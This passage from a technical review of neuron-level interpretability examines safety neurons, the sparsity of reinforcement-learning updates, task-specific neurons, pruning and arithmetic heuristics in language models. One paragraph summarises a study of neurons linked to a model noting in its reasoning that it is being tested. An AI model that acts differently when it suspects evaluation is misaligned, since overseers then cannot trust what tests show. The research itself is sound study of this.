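| BeaverTails | 102% | 97% | 81% |
| RedTeam | 104% | 87% | 67% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 82% | 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 80% | 74% | 77% |

The neurons still recover most of the improvement on all four test sets, none of which the researchers had used to select them. Five training runs with different random seeds also gave sets of neurons that overlapped by over 95%. These neurons are much more stable than the agreement neurons that Yao and colleagues followed through pre-training, presumably because all five runs began with the same pre-trained model.

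Random neurons from the same layers had no effect, but they are a weak control, as they were in the part-of-speech experiment on Llama 3. Most neurons have similar activations in the two models, so copying those activations changes almost nothing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) uses a stricter test for models that process images as well as text. It replaces a neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests, and counts it as a safety neuron only if this makes the model comply more and the increase is significant compared with 300 control neurons.

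The neurons aren't specific to safety either. The top neurons' output vectors promote conjunctions, closing brackets and words about food rather than anything related to safety. When Chen and colleagues used DPO to make the models more helpful, they found many of the same neurons. In Llama 2, copying the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from the helpful model into the safe one made the safe model more helpful but much less safe, and the reverse made the helpful model safer but less helpful. They suggest that this is why safety training often makes models somewhat less helpful.

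Chen and colleagues used (IA)³, which multiplies each neuron's activation by a trained factor and leaves the original weights unchanged. Because this method can only turn existing neurons up or down, the study can't show whether full fine-tuning would reuse them or build something new. They acknowledge that the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown.

Their experiment also gives some evidence about instruction tuning. They copied the same 20,000 activations from the DPO model into the base model, which had received neither instruction tuning nor DPO. In Llama 2, this recovered 67% of the two stages' combined safety improvement on BeaverTails. Copying the activations of neurons selected for what DPO changed can therefore reproduce much of the combined effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much of it came from instruction tuning.

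### Reinforcement learning and small subnetworks

In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the final answer or runs the code. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they included DPO and similar methods. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning.

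They then repeated the training from the start, but allowed only the weights that had changed the first time to change again. In a DPO experiment, 94% of all weights ended up with the same values as after full training, and average accuracy was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% after full training. In a reinforcement learning experiment on mathematics, 90.5% of weights ended up the same, and accuracy was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%. Two DPO runs with different seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance.

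The share of weights that fine-tuning changes seems to depend more on the type of data than on the algorithm. Supervised fine-tuning on one model's own correct answers left about 91% of its weights unchanged. DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues reason that a model needs little correction on text to which it already assigns high probability.

A small set of weights can still involve nearly every neuron. Mukherjee and colleagues found similar shares of changed weights in almost all the weight matrices. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has 12,288 weights in its gate, input and output vectors. If 5% of weights change and the changes are evenly distributed, each neuron has about 600 changed weights. The "subnetwork" of weights that reinforcement learning changes therefore doesn't correspond to a distinct group of neurons.

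Rounding also makes it look as if fewer weights change than actually do. Models usually run in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the weight is rounded to this format. For a weight of 0.01, the limit is about 0.00004, while a typical step in reinforcement learning is 0.000003. They found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, yet 99% look the same after rounding. Training can keep a more precise copy of the weights in which small changes add up, but many may never become large enough to show after rounding.

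Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, remeasured the changes with a test designed for bfloat16. Reinforcement learning left more weights unchanged (36% to 92%) than supervised fine-tuning did (0.6% to 18.8%), but most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They concluded that the locations of the changes are more informative than their number. They compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In one layer's feed-forward matrices, the overlap between two runs (weights changed in both, divided by weights changed in either) was about 0.58, against about 0.44 by chance.

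Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the arrangement of the pre-trained weights, which steers training toward the same weights each time. Rounding could also contribute, because small weights need smaller changes to cross the rounding limit in every run. In either case, the overlap is weak evidence of which weights serve a particular skill. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the original weights in a way that preserved what the model computes, the overlap disappeared. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that changes from different reinforcement learning runs don't share common directions as changes from supervised fine-tuning do. Two runs can therefore change many of the same weights in different ways.

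### Existing mechanisms or new ones

Several studies suggest that reinforcement learning mostly gets a model to use what it already has. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025), a rank-1 part of the update is enough to recover most of the gain in reasoning. A rank-1 change to a matrix has the form abᵀ, where a and b are vectors. If it applies to the matrix K that feeds the neurons, the input to neuron i changes by

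(x · a) × bᵢ

so the whole layer responds to a single direction in the residual stream, and each neuron responds in proportion to its own bᵢ. This can be a very simple change even if it affects every neuron. It is compatible with the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues that the complete updates have nearly full rank, since the remaining parts may have little effect on behaviour. The study also found that training mainly affected a few important tokens, including words like "Wait" that introduce a correction, and that the original model found the trained model's reasoning about as predictable as its own. This supports reuse, because reasoning of a new kind should have surprised the original model.

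*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from small models trained to play tic-tac-toe. Reinforcement learning changed which features dominated the middle layers, but neither added nor removed information about the game's concepts. The models improved by making more use of cues in the prompt. The researchers read activations only at the last token of the prompt and in 11 of 28 layers, so they would have missed anything the models computed while writing out their reasoning.

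*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) follows individual neurons through all three stages of training in OLMo 3, whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage. It concerns evaluation awareness, here meaning that a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably being tested. The study compares each neuron's activations at such passages with those elsewhere in the reasoning, using

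d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation)

The model mentioned being tested about as often after DPO as after supervised fine-tuning, and much more often after reinforcement learning. Across the stages, more neurons reached a d above 1 or below −1, and the most selective neurons became more selective.

A rise in d could mean that reinforcement learning strengthened neurons that were already sensitive to signs of a test, or that it gave other neurons this role. Comparing the lists of neurons from each stage would help to distinguish the two. If most neurons on the final list already had a moderate d after supervised fine-tuning, that would favour the first explanation. To test this causally, researchers could copy those neurons' activations from the final model into the earlier one, as Chen and colleagues did for safety, and check whether the earlier model starts to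 mention being tested.

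## Neurons for whole tasks in chat models

A chat model can classify reviews, answer questions or summarise articles, depending on the instruction in the prompt. Several studies have searched for a separate set of neurons behind each of these tasks. A whole task is a broader target than a part of speech or a language because it combines several abilities. To classify a review, for example, a model has to follow the instruction, judge the sentiment and answer with one of the allowed labels. Accuracy falls if the model fails at any of these steps, so a drop doesn't show which step depended on the neurons.

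Much of this work goes back to a search for facts. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, describe how Dai and colleagues (2022) looked for "knowledge neurons" in BERT with incomplete statements such as "Paris is the capital of". Dai and colleagues scored each neuron by integrated gradients of the probability of "France", with a baseline of zero, and kept the neurons whose score exceeded a threshold. A high score means that the neuron makes "France" more likely in this sentence, but a neuron that promotes the names of countries in general would do that too. Niu and colleagues (2024) challenged the idea in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*

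### Gradients at special tokens

In *Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?*, Song, He and colleagues (2024) define task-specific neurons as neurons with a large effect on one task and a minimal effect on others. They looked for these neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 chat model, using eight tasks. Each prompt contained an instruction, five solved examples and special tokens marking where the user's turn begins and ends.

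They first added random noise to one token at a time, in one feed-forward layer at a time, and recorded the probability of the right label. Noise on the special tokens had the largest effect, so they computed their score only at those tokens. They ran the model on a task's data and calculated the loss

L = −Σ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the positions i that hold a special token. They then took the gradient of L with respect to the gate matrix G of each layer, added it up over the task's data, and reduced it to one number per neuron. The 17,613 neurons with the largest values, 5% of the total, became the neurons for that task.

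Taken literally, this formula scores neurons by how much they matter for predicting the turn markers. The label appears only in the text before the next marker, so it is never the token being predicted. The method could therefore select neurons that keep the model in the question-and-answer format, which all eight tasks share.

Song and colleagues tested the neurons by multiplying their activations by 0 or 0.05 to inhibit them and by 1.5 or 2 to amplify them, using whichever value worked best for each task. The table shows accuracy under inhibition, in percent. "Other tasks" is the average accuracy on the remaining seven tasks under the same intervention. The guessing rates are based on the assumption that all labels are equally common.

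| Task | Guessing | Target, before | Target, after | Other tasks, before | Other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (answers from a document) | – | 38.7 | 3.4 | 59.3 | 27.3 |
| Sentiment (tweets) | 50 | 68.8 | 3.3 | 55.0 | 18.4 |
| Queries (is a clarification correct?) | 50 | 64.9 | 17.2 | 55.6 | 31.4 |
| Law (type of legal sentence) | 50 | 76.0 | 16.4 | 54.0 | 24.4 |
| News (topic) | 25 | 66.2 | 7.4 | 55.4 | 29.4 |
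| Cause (does one sentence result from another?) | 50 | 54.4 | 35.7 | 57.1 | 29.8 |
| Emotion (tweets) | 17 | 37.4 | 2.2 | 59.5 | 19.7 |
| Medical (do two questions match?) | 50 | 47.7 | 27.8 | 58.0 | 34.3 |
| Average, as published | | 56.8 | 13.8 | 56.8 | 26.8 |

The target task lost 43 points on average, and the other tasks lost 30. Song and colleagues define task-specific neurons as having a minimal effect on other tasks, so these neurons are not task-specific by their definition. For cause, emotion and medical questions, the other tasks lost more points than the target, although emotion had few points to lose.

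Song and colleagues combine the two effects into one score, the drop on the target task minus the change on the other tasks. The published averages give

(56.8 − 13.8) − |56.8 − 26.8| = 43.0 − 30.0 = 13.0

but the paper prints 14.0. The eight separate target accuracies also average 14.2 rather than 13.8, and a calculation from the separate results gives 12.7. These errors don't change the ranking of methods. The next-best method, which takes gradients at all tokens, scored 3.7, and LAPE, the firing-rate method for finding language neurons, scored −7.0.

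A more serious weakness is that the score rises with the overall strength of an intervention, even when selectivity stays the same. A method that lowers the target by 20 points and other tasks by 15 scores 5, while one with twice the effect on everything scores 10. The ratio of the two drops avoids this. It is 43/30, or 1.4, for the special-token method and 20.7/17.0, or 1.2, for gradients at all tokens, so most of the special-token method's advantage in the published score comes from its larger overall effect.

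### Accuracy below guessing

After inhibition, accuracy was below the rate expected from guessing on all seven tasks with fixed labels. A model that could no longer recognise sentiment but still answered "positive" or "negative" would be right about half the time. Llama was right only 3.3% of the time, so it must have almost always given either the wrong label or an answer that was neither label.

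The published examples support the first explanation. When asked for the sentiment of a tweet, the model wrote about the biggest stars in pop culture. Song and colleagues describe the outputs as fluent but irrelevant. Perplexity on a set of instructions and answers rose from 3.48 to 3.68 at most, so the model could still produce ordinary text. It seems to have lost the ability to follow instructions, which all the tasks require. The experiment can't show whether it could still recognise sentiment.

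Amplification gives little support for separate task neurons either. The published average for target accuracy fell from 56.8% to 54.0%, though the eight separate results average 55.9%, still a slight decline. Accuracy rose by 5.1 points on cause and 2.5 on questions, barely changed on sentiment, emotion and medical questions, and fell by 7.0 points on law, 6.0 on news and 2.8 on queries. Amplifying random neurons gave an average of 55.5%.

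### Testing specificity across tasks

Averages over "other tasks" don't show which tasks lose accuracy together. Song and colleagues also published the result for every combination of neurons and task, which allows a stricter test. In the next table, each row is the task whose neurons they inhibited, and each column is the task they tested. The values are percentages of the intact model's accuracy.

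| Neurons inhibited | Questions | Sentiment | Queries | Law | News | Cause | Emotion | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | **2** | 18 | 74 | 25 | 18 | 73 | 32 | 101 |
| Sentiment | 24 | **5** | 49 | 15 | 35 | 36 | 12 | 62 |
| Queries | 100 | 30 | **26** | 29 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 52 |
| Law | 19 | 24 | 59 | **21** | 21 | 73 | 31 | 97 |
| News | 19 | 49 | 80 | 19 | **6** | 84 | 58 | 72 |
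| Cause | 81 | 34 | 70 | 27 | 20 | **66** | 61 | 69 |
| Emotion | 22 | 12 | 70 | 12 | 13 | 57 | **6** | 84 |
| Medical | 115 | 36 | 37 | 54 | 49 | 64 | 104 | **58** |

If a set of neurons is specific to a task, the bold value should be the lowest in its row, because the neurons should damage that task most. It should also be the lowest in its column, because no other set should damage the task more. Both conditions hold for questions, sentiment, queries, news and emotion, but neither holds for law, cause or medical questions.

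The columns matter because some tasks are easier to disrupt than others. Accuracy on law fell to between 12% and 54% of its normal level, depending on which set of neurons Song and colleagues inhibited, while accuracy on medical questions never fell below 52%. Inhibiting the neurons for emotion, sentiment or news reduced accuracy on law more than inhibiting law's own neurons, which reduced it by almost four-fifths. Someone who tested only the law neurons, and only on law, might conclude from that drop that these were neurons for legal text.

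Li and Subramani's specificity measure accounts for this fragility by subtracting the average damage that the neuron sets for other tasks do to the same task. On the table's results, it averages 13.4 percentage points, with 23.5 for queries, 3.5 for law and −0.2 for cause. The neurons of Song and colleagues are therefore partly specific to some tasks. Li and Subramani's own neuron circuits averaged 29.4 points, though with other tasks and models. Han and colleagues later extended this kind of cross-task comparison to 46 tasks.

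The table also shows that inhibiting the emotion neurons reduced performance on law and news to about the same level as on sentiment, although neither law nor news has much to do with emotion. This complicates an explanation by Song and colleagues, who note that the neurons for sentiment and emotion strongly affect each other's task and attribute this to the similarity of the tasks.

### Training only the selected neurons

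In *Towards Understanding Multi-Task Learning (Generalization) of LLMs*, Leng and Xiong (2024) switched neurons off and added a test in which they trained only those neurons and checked whether the model learned the task. They used six classification tasks, such as film reviews and paraphrases, and six generation tasks, such as summarising news.

They scored each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the loss. For each task, they selected the 10% of neurons with the highest scores. The table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B. For the upper half, they fine-tuned the model on all the tasks and then switched neurons off. For the lower half, they started from the model without this fine-tuning.

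| | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 87.7 | 45.6 |
| Random 10% switched off | 84.8 | 42.3 |
| Task neurons switched off | 76.0 | 32.0 |
| Model before training | 53.3 | 19.8 |
| Random 10% trained | 54.8 | 22.5 |
| Task neurons trained | 83.2 | 37.0 |

Switching off the task neurons did about four times as much damage as switching off random ones, so those selected matter more than average. But as with the part-of-speech units in Llama 3, this comparison can't show that the task neurons are specific to the task.

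The training results look more impressive. Training the task neurons raised classification accuracy by 29.9 points, compared with 1.5 for random neurons. Much of this difference could come from how the score works, however. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output on one token. A neuron adds hᵢvᵢ to that output, so

score = |hᵢ × (vᵢ · g)|

gradient for the output vector vᵢ = hᵢ × g

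A neuron's score and the gradient for its output vector both contain the activation hᵢ. A neuron that is almost inactive on the task therefore has a score near zero and receives almost no gradient for its output vector, so it can hardly learn. Selecting neurons with high scores favours those that training can change quickly, while a random selection includes many that are nearly inactive. A harder comparison would be to train the neurons selected for an unrelated task.

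Mondal and colleagues saw no such gap between language neurons and random ones, but they also trained the attention layers. Some of the improvement that Leng and Xiong found may also be in how the model formats its answers. Before training, the model correctly judged whether two questions mean the same thing 42.1% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing if the two answers are equally common.

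### Overlap, generalisation and forgetting

Training on one task sometimes improves another. Leng and Xiong asked whether this happens because the tasks share neurons. They trained a model on three tasks at once, varied the fraction of task neurons they allowed to change, and tested it on those three tasks and six others.

As Leng and Xiong trained more neurons, performance on other tasks of the same type kept rising, and so did the overlap between the trained neurons and the neurons for the test tasks. Overlap would rise even if the neurons were chosen at random. If two random sets each contain a share p of all neurons, they are expected to have a share p of their neurons in common, which is 10% when p is 10% and 70% when p is 70%. Leng and Xiong also report an experiment that controls for the number of trained parameters, and its results support their conclusion that overlap contributes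 to the improvement.

But overlap doesn't guarantee that training on one task will help with another. Training on classification tasks didn't help with generation at all, however many neurons changed. Leng and Xiong suggest that generation is harder because the model has to produce a whole text rather than one label.

On the tasks the model trained on, classification performance peaked when 70% of the task neurons could change, and generation performance peaked at 50%. Leng and Xiong attribute the decline beyond those points to interference between tasks. When they trained a separate model for each task, performance kept improving as more neurons could change.

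They also compared the weights of the neurons for a training task with those of the neurons for a test task, this time in models trained with all weights free to change. Similarity between these weights correlated with performance on the test task at 0.79 to 0.97. Each correlation comes from only six models, three trained on classification and three on generation, so a measure that only separated these two types could also produce a high correlation. The six rank correlations, which depend less on the size of the gap between the two types, were 0.71 to 0.83, and only one had a p-value below 0.05.

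The most practical use of the neurons is against catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new tasks one after another. Leng and Xiong updated only the current task's neurons at each stage. They tested this on two benchmarks and measured average accuracy on all tasks after the last stage.

| Method | Shorter benchmark | Longer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Train all weights in sequence | 47.1 | 34.6 |
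| Train only the current task's neurons | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| The same, weighted by task similarity | 73.3 | 72.0 |
| O-LoRA | 76.1 | 71.6 |
| Separate model for each task | 77.2 | 84.5 |

Restricting training to task neurons prevented most of the forgetting on the shorter benchmark. But O-LoRA, which doesn't select neurons, did about as well. It gives each task its own small update and keeps the updates at right angles to one another. The benefit may therefore come from keeping the changes for different tasks apart, whether or not the selected neurons already had a special role in the task. Training a different random set of neurons for each task would help test this.

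### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

Most methods look for neurons that support the right answer, but Yao and colleagues found five neurons in their agreement circuit that weakened the model's preference for the right verb. In *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2026) searched for both kinds of neuron across four tasks: recognising names, dividing sentences into phrases, classifying sentiment and answering commonsense questions. They turned every task into multiple-choice questions with four options.

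This format raises two problems. The first is that a neuron can make all four option letters more likely without favouring the right one. Suppose the model gives the right letter a probability of 20%, each wrong letter 10%, and all other words 50% together. A neuron that doubles the odds of the four letters relative to all other words raises the right one to 40/150, or 27%. A method that scores the probability of the right letter would count this neuron as helpful. Li and colleagues therefore use only the right letter's share among the four options, which stays at 40%.

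The other problem is that a model can get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. Li and colleagues made three versions of each question with the options in different orders, computed integrated gradients on each, and added up the scores. A neuron that merely promotes the letter B gets a positive score when B is right and a negative one when it is wrong, and these scores largely cancel when added.

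They did this for just five questions per task. For each question, they listed the 5,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 5,000 with the lowest, and dropped any neuron that appeared on the high list for one question and the low list for another. They then added up each remaining neuron's scores across questions and kept the 100 neurons with the highest totals as "good" and the 100 with the lowest as "bad".

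The test used 100 other questions, again in three versions. Besides ordinary accuracy, Li and colleagues counted how many questions the model answered correctly in at least two of three versions. Independent guesses would meet this standard in

3 × (1/4)² × (3/4) + (1/4)³ = 10/64

or 15.6% of cases, compared with 25% for a single version. The stricter measure thus reduces the effect of luck without removing it.

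To make the model worse, they set the activations of good neurons to zero and doubled those of bad ones. To improve it, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons each time (about 0.03% of the feed-forward neurons in a 7B model). The table gives the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Aim | Good neurons only | Bad neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Worse | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% |
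| Llama 2 7B | Better | 14.3% | 10.8% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Worse | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Better | 19.3% | 19.3% | 22.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | Worse | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | Better | 7.9% | 3.7% | 9.2% |

The improvements are more informative than the losses, because many changes can damage a model, but raising accuracy by accident is much harder. Doubling an activation, for example, may do damage simply by pushing the network into an unusual state. Changing random neurons to improve Llama 2 7B raised accuracy by only 0.7%. Silencing bad neurons alone improves accuracy, which is good evidence that some neurons push the model toward wrong options.

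The advantage of combining both kinds is less certain. Li and colleagues tried every mixture from no good neurons to only good ones, in steps of 10%, and reported the best result. Since the mixtures include both extremes, the best result on a task can't be worse than using one kind alone. If they picked the mixture on the same questions they used for the test, the reported gains are also too high. Competing methods found only good neurons, so there was no mixture to choose.

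Some neurons appeared in the sets for all four tasks, and changing them affected all four. After Li and colleagues excluded these shared neurons, attempts to harm one task mainly harmed that task, but attempts to improve one sometimes improved others too. Some neurons helped with one task and hindered another, so a neuron is "good" or "bad" only for a particular task.

### Why a drop on the target task proves little

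Some parts of a model are necessary for everything it does. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal disables a whole model. They added strong random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked the units by how much their activations changed on average. Then they set units to zero in ranked order, adding one at a time, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

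Across 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this took between 3 and 45 units. In Gemma 7B, removing three units raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. In three models with 70 to 72 billion parameters, scores fell to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics, factual knowledge and following instructions.

These units are probably not neurons in the sense this report uses for feed-forward layers. Qin and colleagues count 1.1 billion of them in a 72-billion-parameter model, while Llama 2 7B has 352,256 hidden feed-forward units. Most of the critical units are in the down-projection, the matrix V that produces the layer's output, so these units may be coordinates of that output. Removing the top 1,000 units from the two matrices that come before V did much less damage.

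The model collapses only when the units are removed together. Llama 3.2 1B has four of them and a normal perplexity of 17.9. Removing any three raised perplexity to no more than 24.9, but removing all four raised it to 1.6 million. Testing units one by one would therefore have missed them.

If a researcher had found these four units with a sentiment dataset and tested them only on sentiment, removing them would have cut accuracy to zero, while removing four random units would probably have changed nothing. The set would have looked small, necessary and far more important than a random one, despite having no special connection to sentiment. Qin and colleagues found the same units with different kinds of text, in five languages, and again after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A set can stay the same across datasets and kinds of training because every task depends on it.

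The hypothetical case doesn't mean that the task neurons in other studies include these units. Ranking by gradients or by activation failed to find them in the largest models, and removing up to 1,000 units chosen by those rankings raised perplexity only modestly. In Song and colleagues' experiments, too, perplexity barely changed, so the model had not collapsed in this way. Both studies show general damage, but in one the model loses the ability to produce text, while in Song and colleagues' experiments the text seems to stay fluent but unrelated to the instruction.

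Tasks also share many neurons when the neurons are chosen only for being very active. *SelectInfer* (Kabakibo, Schniedermeyer and colleagues, 2026) is about running models on small devices by loading only some of their neurons. It selected the 40% of neurons in each layer of Llama 3.2 3B that were most active on question answering, and did the same for summarisation and translation. Any two tasks shared about 68% to 72% of these neurons, compared with 40% expected for random sets. Different batches of prompts from the same task shared 59% to 70%, no more than different tasks did, but the batches were smaller, which made their lists of neurons noisier. Elsewhere the paper reports an overlap between tasks of only 24% to 26%. This is less than random sets of this size would share, so the figure probably excludes neurons that the tasks have in common, although the description doesn't include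 such a step.

One remedy is to remove shared neurons before testing, as Chen, Dejl and Toni did in Llama 2 7B. They gave less weight to neurons that scored highly on many questions and dropped the most common ones, some of which promoted option letters or words like "the". This left an average of about 13 neurons per question on school subjects and 15 per question in a second dataset, which covers six languages. They then suppressed these neurons and divided the average change in the right answer's probability by the change for questions from unrelated fields. A ratio of 1 means that suppressing the neurons affected unrelated questions just as much.

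| Method | School subjects | Languages |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted knowledge neurons | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| New method, common neurons kept | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| New method, common neurons removed | 5.6 | 36.0 |

The adapted knowledge neurons affected unrelated subjects as much as the intended one. Removing common neurons tripled the ratio for school subjects. This increase is expected, because the method rejects neurons that matter for many questions, and the ratio is higher for neurons that have little effect on unrelated questions. Ratios like 36 also need some caution, because they become very large when the change on unrelated questions is close to zero.

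### Pruning specialised models

Another way to test task neurons is to delete the neurons that a task doesn't seem to need. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, did this with versions of Qwen2.5 that its developers had specialised for mathematics or code. They recorded each neuron's average absolute activation on 800 prompts from the target task and on prompts from two other tasks, questions about a text and everyday conversation. The score is

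S = (average on target − average on other tasks) / standard deviation

They removed the lowest-scoring neurons, taking the same share from each layer. The table gives percent accuracy on school-level word problems for the mathematics models and on short programming tasks for the code models. The last row shows accuracy after they trained the pruned model further on its own task.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Code, 7B | Code, 1.5B |
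|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| 35%, then fine-tuned | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

Removing random neurons did more damage at every level, so the score does help identify the neurons the task needs. When Siam and colleagues instead removed about the top-ranked 10% of neurons, performance collapsed completely. They conclude that critical information for the task is concentrated in a small part of the network.

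The collapse would be evidence of neurons for mathematics only if the same model could still answer questions about a text and hold a conversation. Without that comparison, the collapse could equally come from removing neurons that the model needs for any long answer.

The errors of the pruned models show that even low-scoring neurons can have general functions. After losing 30% of its neurons, the larger mathematics model failed to end 99.7% of its answers properly, usually because it repeated itself or never produced an end-of-answer token. It still solved 68.7% of the problems because it often gave the right answer before it got stuck. Some of the deleted neurons had apparently helped it end its answers. When 35% of the neurons were removed, fine-tuning reduced these failures from 99.6% to 18.1%, so the remaining neurons could take over much of this function.

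The choice of comparison tasks also limits what "specific" means here. Siam and colleagues left code out of the comparison for the mathematics models, and mathematics out of the one for the code models, because earlier work suggested that the two share structure. A neuron that responds to symbols and step-by-step procedures of any kind could therefore rank near the top in both.

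## Neurons for arithmetic

What a neuron computes is easier to test in arithmetic than in sentiment or legal text, because the answers are easy to check and an experimenter can give a model every sum in a range. If a neuron seems to respond to even numbers, one can record its activation for all 90,000 or so pairs of numbers up to 300 and see whether the pattern holds. Two studies of closely related Llama models give different accounts of how they add. One describes thousands of neurons that each follow a narrow rule, and the other describes 28 that together carry out addition.

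### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models learn a general procedure for arithmetic or memorise answers. They studied Llama 3 8B, which represents every number up to 1,000 as a single token, on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Three attention heads copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the final position. The feed-forward layers from layer 16 onward then produce the answer there.

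They ranked the neurons in these 16 layers by activation patching, separately for each operator. Keeping the top 200 neurons per layer and setting the others in those layers to their average activations preserved most of the model's arithmetic. Many of the top neurons had a recognisable pattern. For example, neuron 12439 in layer 24 activates strongly on subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and its output vector raises the logits of those results.

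Nikankin and colleagues call such rules heuristics. A rule can concern a range, a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. To match neurons to rules automatically, they counted the prompts that fit a rule. They then took the same number of prompts, choosing those on which the neuron was most active or, if the rule concerned the result, those on which it contributed most to the right answer. If at least 60% of these prompts fit the rule, they assigned the rule to the neuron. For each operator, 91% of the 3,200 top neurons matched at least one rule. A high percentage is less surprising than it sounds, because they had drawn up the list of rules by looking at the neurons and each neuron had many rules to match.

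### One sum worked through the rules

Take 42 + 212 = 254. The table applies the rules of four neurons that Nikankin and colleagues published as examples for addition.

| Neuron | Rule | Expected on 42 + 212 |
|---|---|---|
| 10226, layer 16 | The first number is at most 50 | Active |
| 1463, layer 17 | A number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5 | Active |
| 9208, layer 31 | The result is in or near the 250s | Active |
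| 2919, layer 31 | The middle digit of the result is 6 | Inactive |

The first two neurons respond to the numbers in the question and don't promote the right answer directly. The numbers that neuron 1463 promotes most include 2, 542 and 792. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons often supply information to later layers. Neuron 9208 affects the answer directly, since the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.

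Suppose a second neuron responds to even results and a third to results that leave remainder 4 when divided by 5. Suppose also that these two and neuron 9208 each add 1 to the logit of every number that fits their rule. Then 254, the right answer, gains 3, while 252, 259 and 264 gain only 2 each. The three neurons together identify the right answer, although none of them does so alone. Without the neuron for even results, 254 would tie with 259.

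Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by setting all neurons with a given rule to zero. Accuracy on sums that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell by less. If several rules support each answer, removing one should cause only a partial drop. When they chose a sum and removed neurons from several rules that fit it, the model failed much more often than when they removed the same number of neurons with other rules.

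They also looked at why the model makes mistakes. The sums it got wrong had more matching neurons than the ones it got right, so the mistakes didn't come from a lack of rules. But the neurons' total contribution to the right answer was slightly lower on the sums it got wrong.

### Adding months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding 8 and 6 and then converting 14 to February. Earlier work had found that language models represent weekdays and months as points on a circle, so a model could instead answer by moving six steps around the circle.

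The model answered every question about months correctly when the count stayed within the year, but only 55% when it passed December. This suggests that the model doesn't count around a circle, where the step from December to January would be no harder than any other.

To locate the addition, Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one piece of information. It trains a matrix R with k columns, all perpendicular and of length 1, on pairs of prompts:

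1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual streams h₁ and h₂ at the last token.
2. Rerun the first prompt with h₁ + R(Rᵀh₂ − Rᵀh₁) in place of h₁. This copies the part of h₂ that lies along the columns of R and leaves the rest of h₁ alone.
3. Adjust R, but not the model, to make the expected answer more likely.

The expected answer after the swap depends on what information R carries. Suppose the first prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If R carries the starting month, the swap should produce December (two months after October). If R carries the number of months, it should produce October (six months after April). If R carries the result, it should produce April (the answer to the second prompt).

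Feucht and colleagues trained a separate R for questions about months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. On held-out pairs from the first three tasks, they could swap either input with 93% to 99% accuracy just before the feed-forward layer in layer 18. Just after it, swapping an input was much less accurate, but swapping the result worked in 85% to 98% of pairs. This feed-forward layer therefore seems to combine the two inputs. The subspaces used only 8 to 16 of the residual stream's 4,096 dimensions.

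### From the subspace to 28 neurons

Next they looked for neurons in layer 18 that write into the subspace for the result. A neuron's score is the length of the part of its output vector that lies in the subspace, divided by the vector's full length:

ω = ‖Rᵀvᵢ‖ / ‖vᵢ‖

For a random vector and a 16-dimensional subspace, this would be about √(16/4096), or 0.06. Feucht and colleagues set the threshold at 0.4 by eye. Of the layer's 14,336 neurons, 28 passed the threshold for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. All the neurons for the other tasks were among the 28 for addition, except one for hours, which they ignored.

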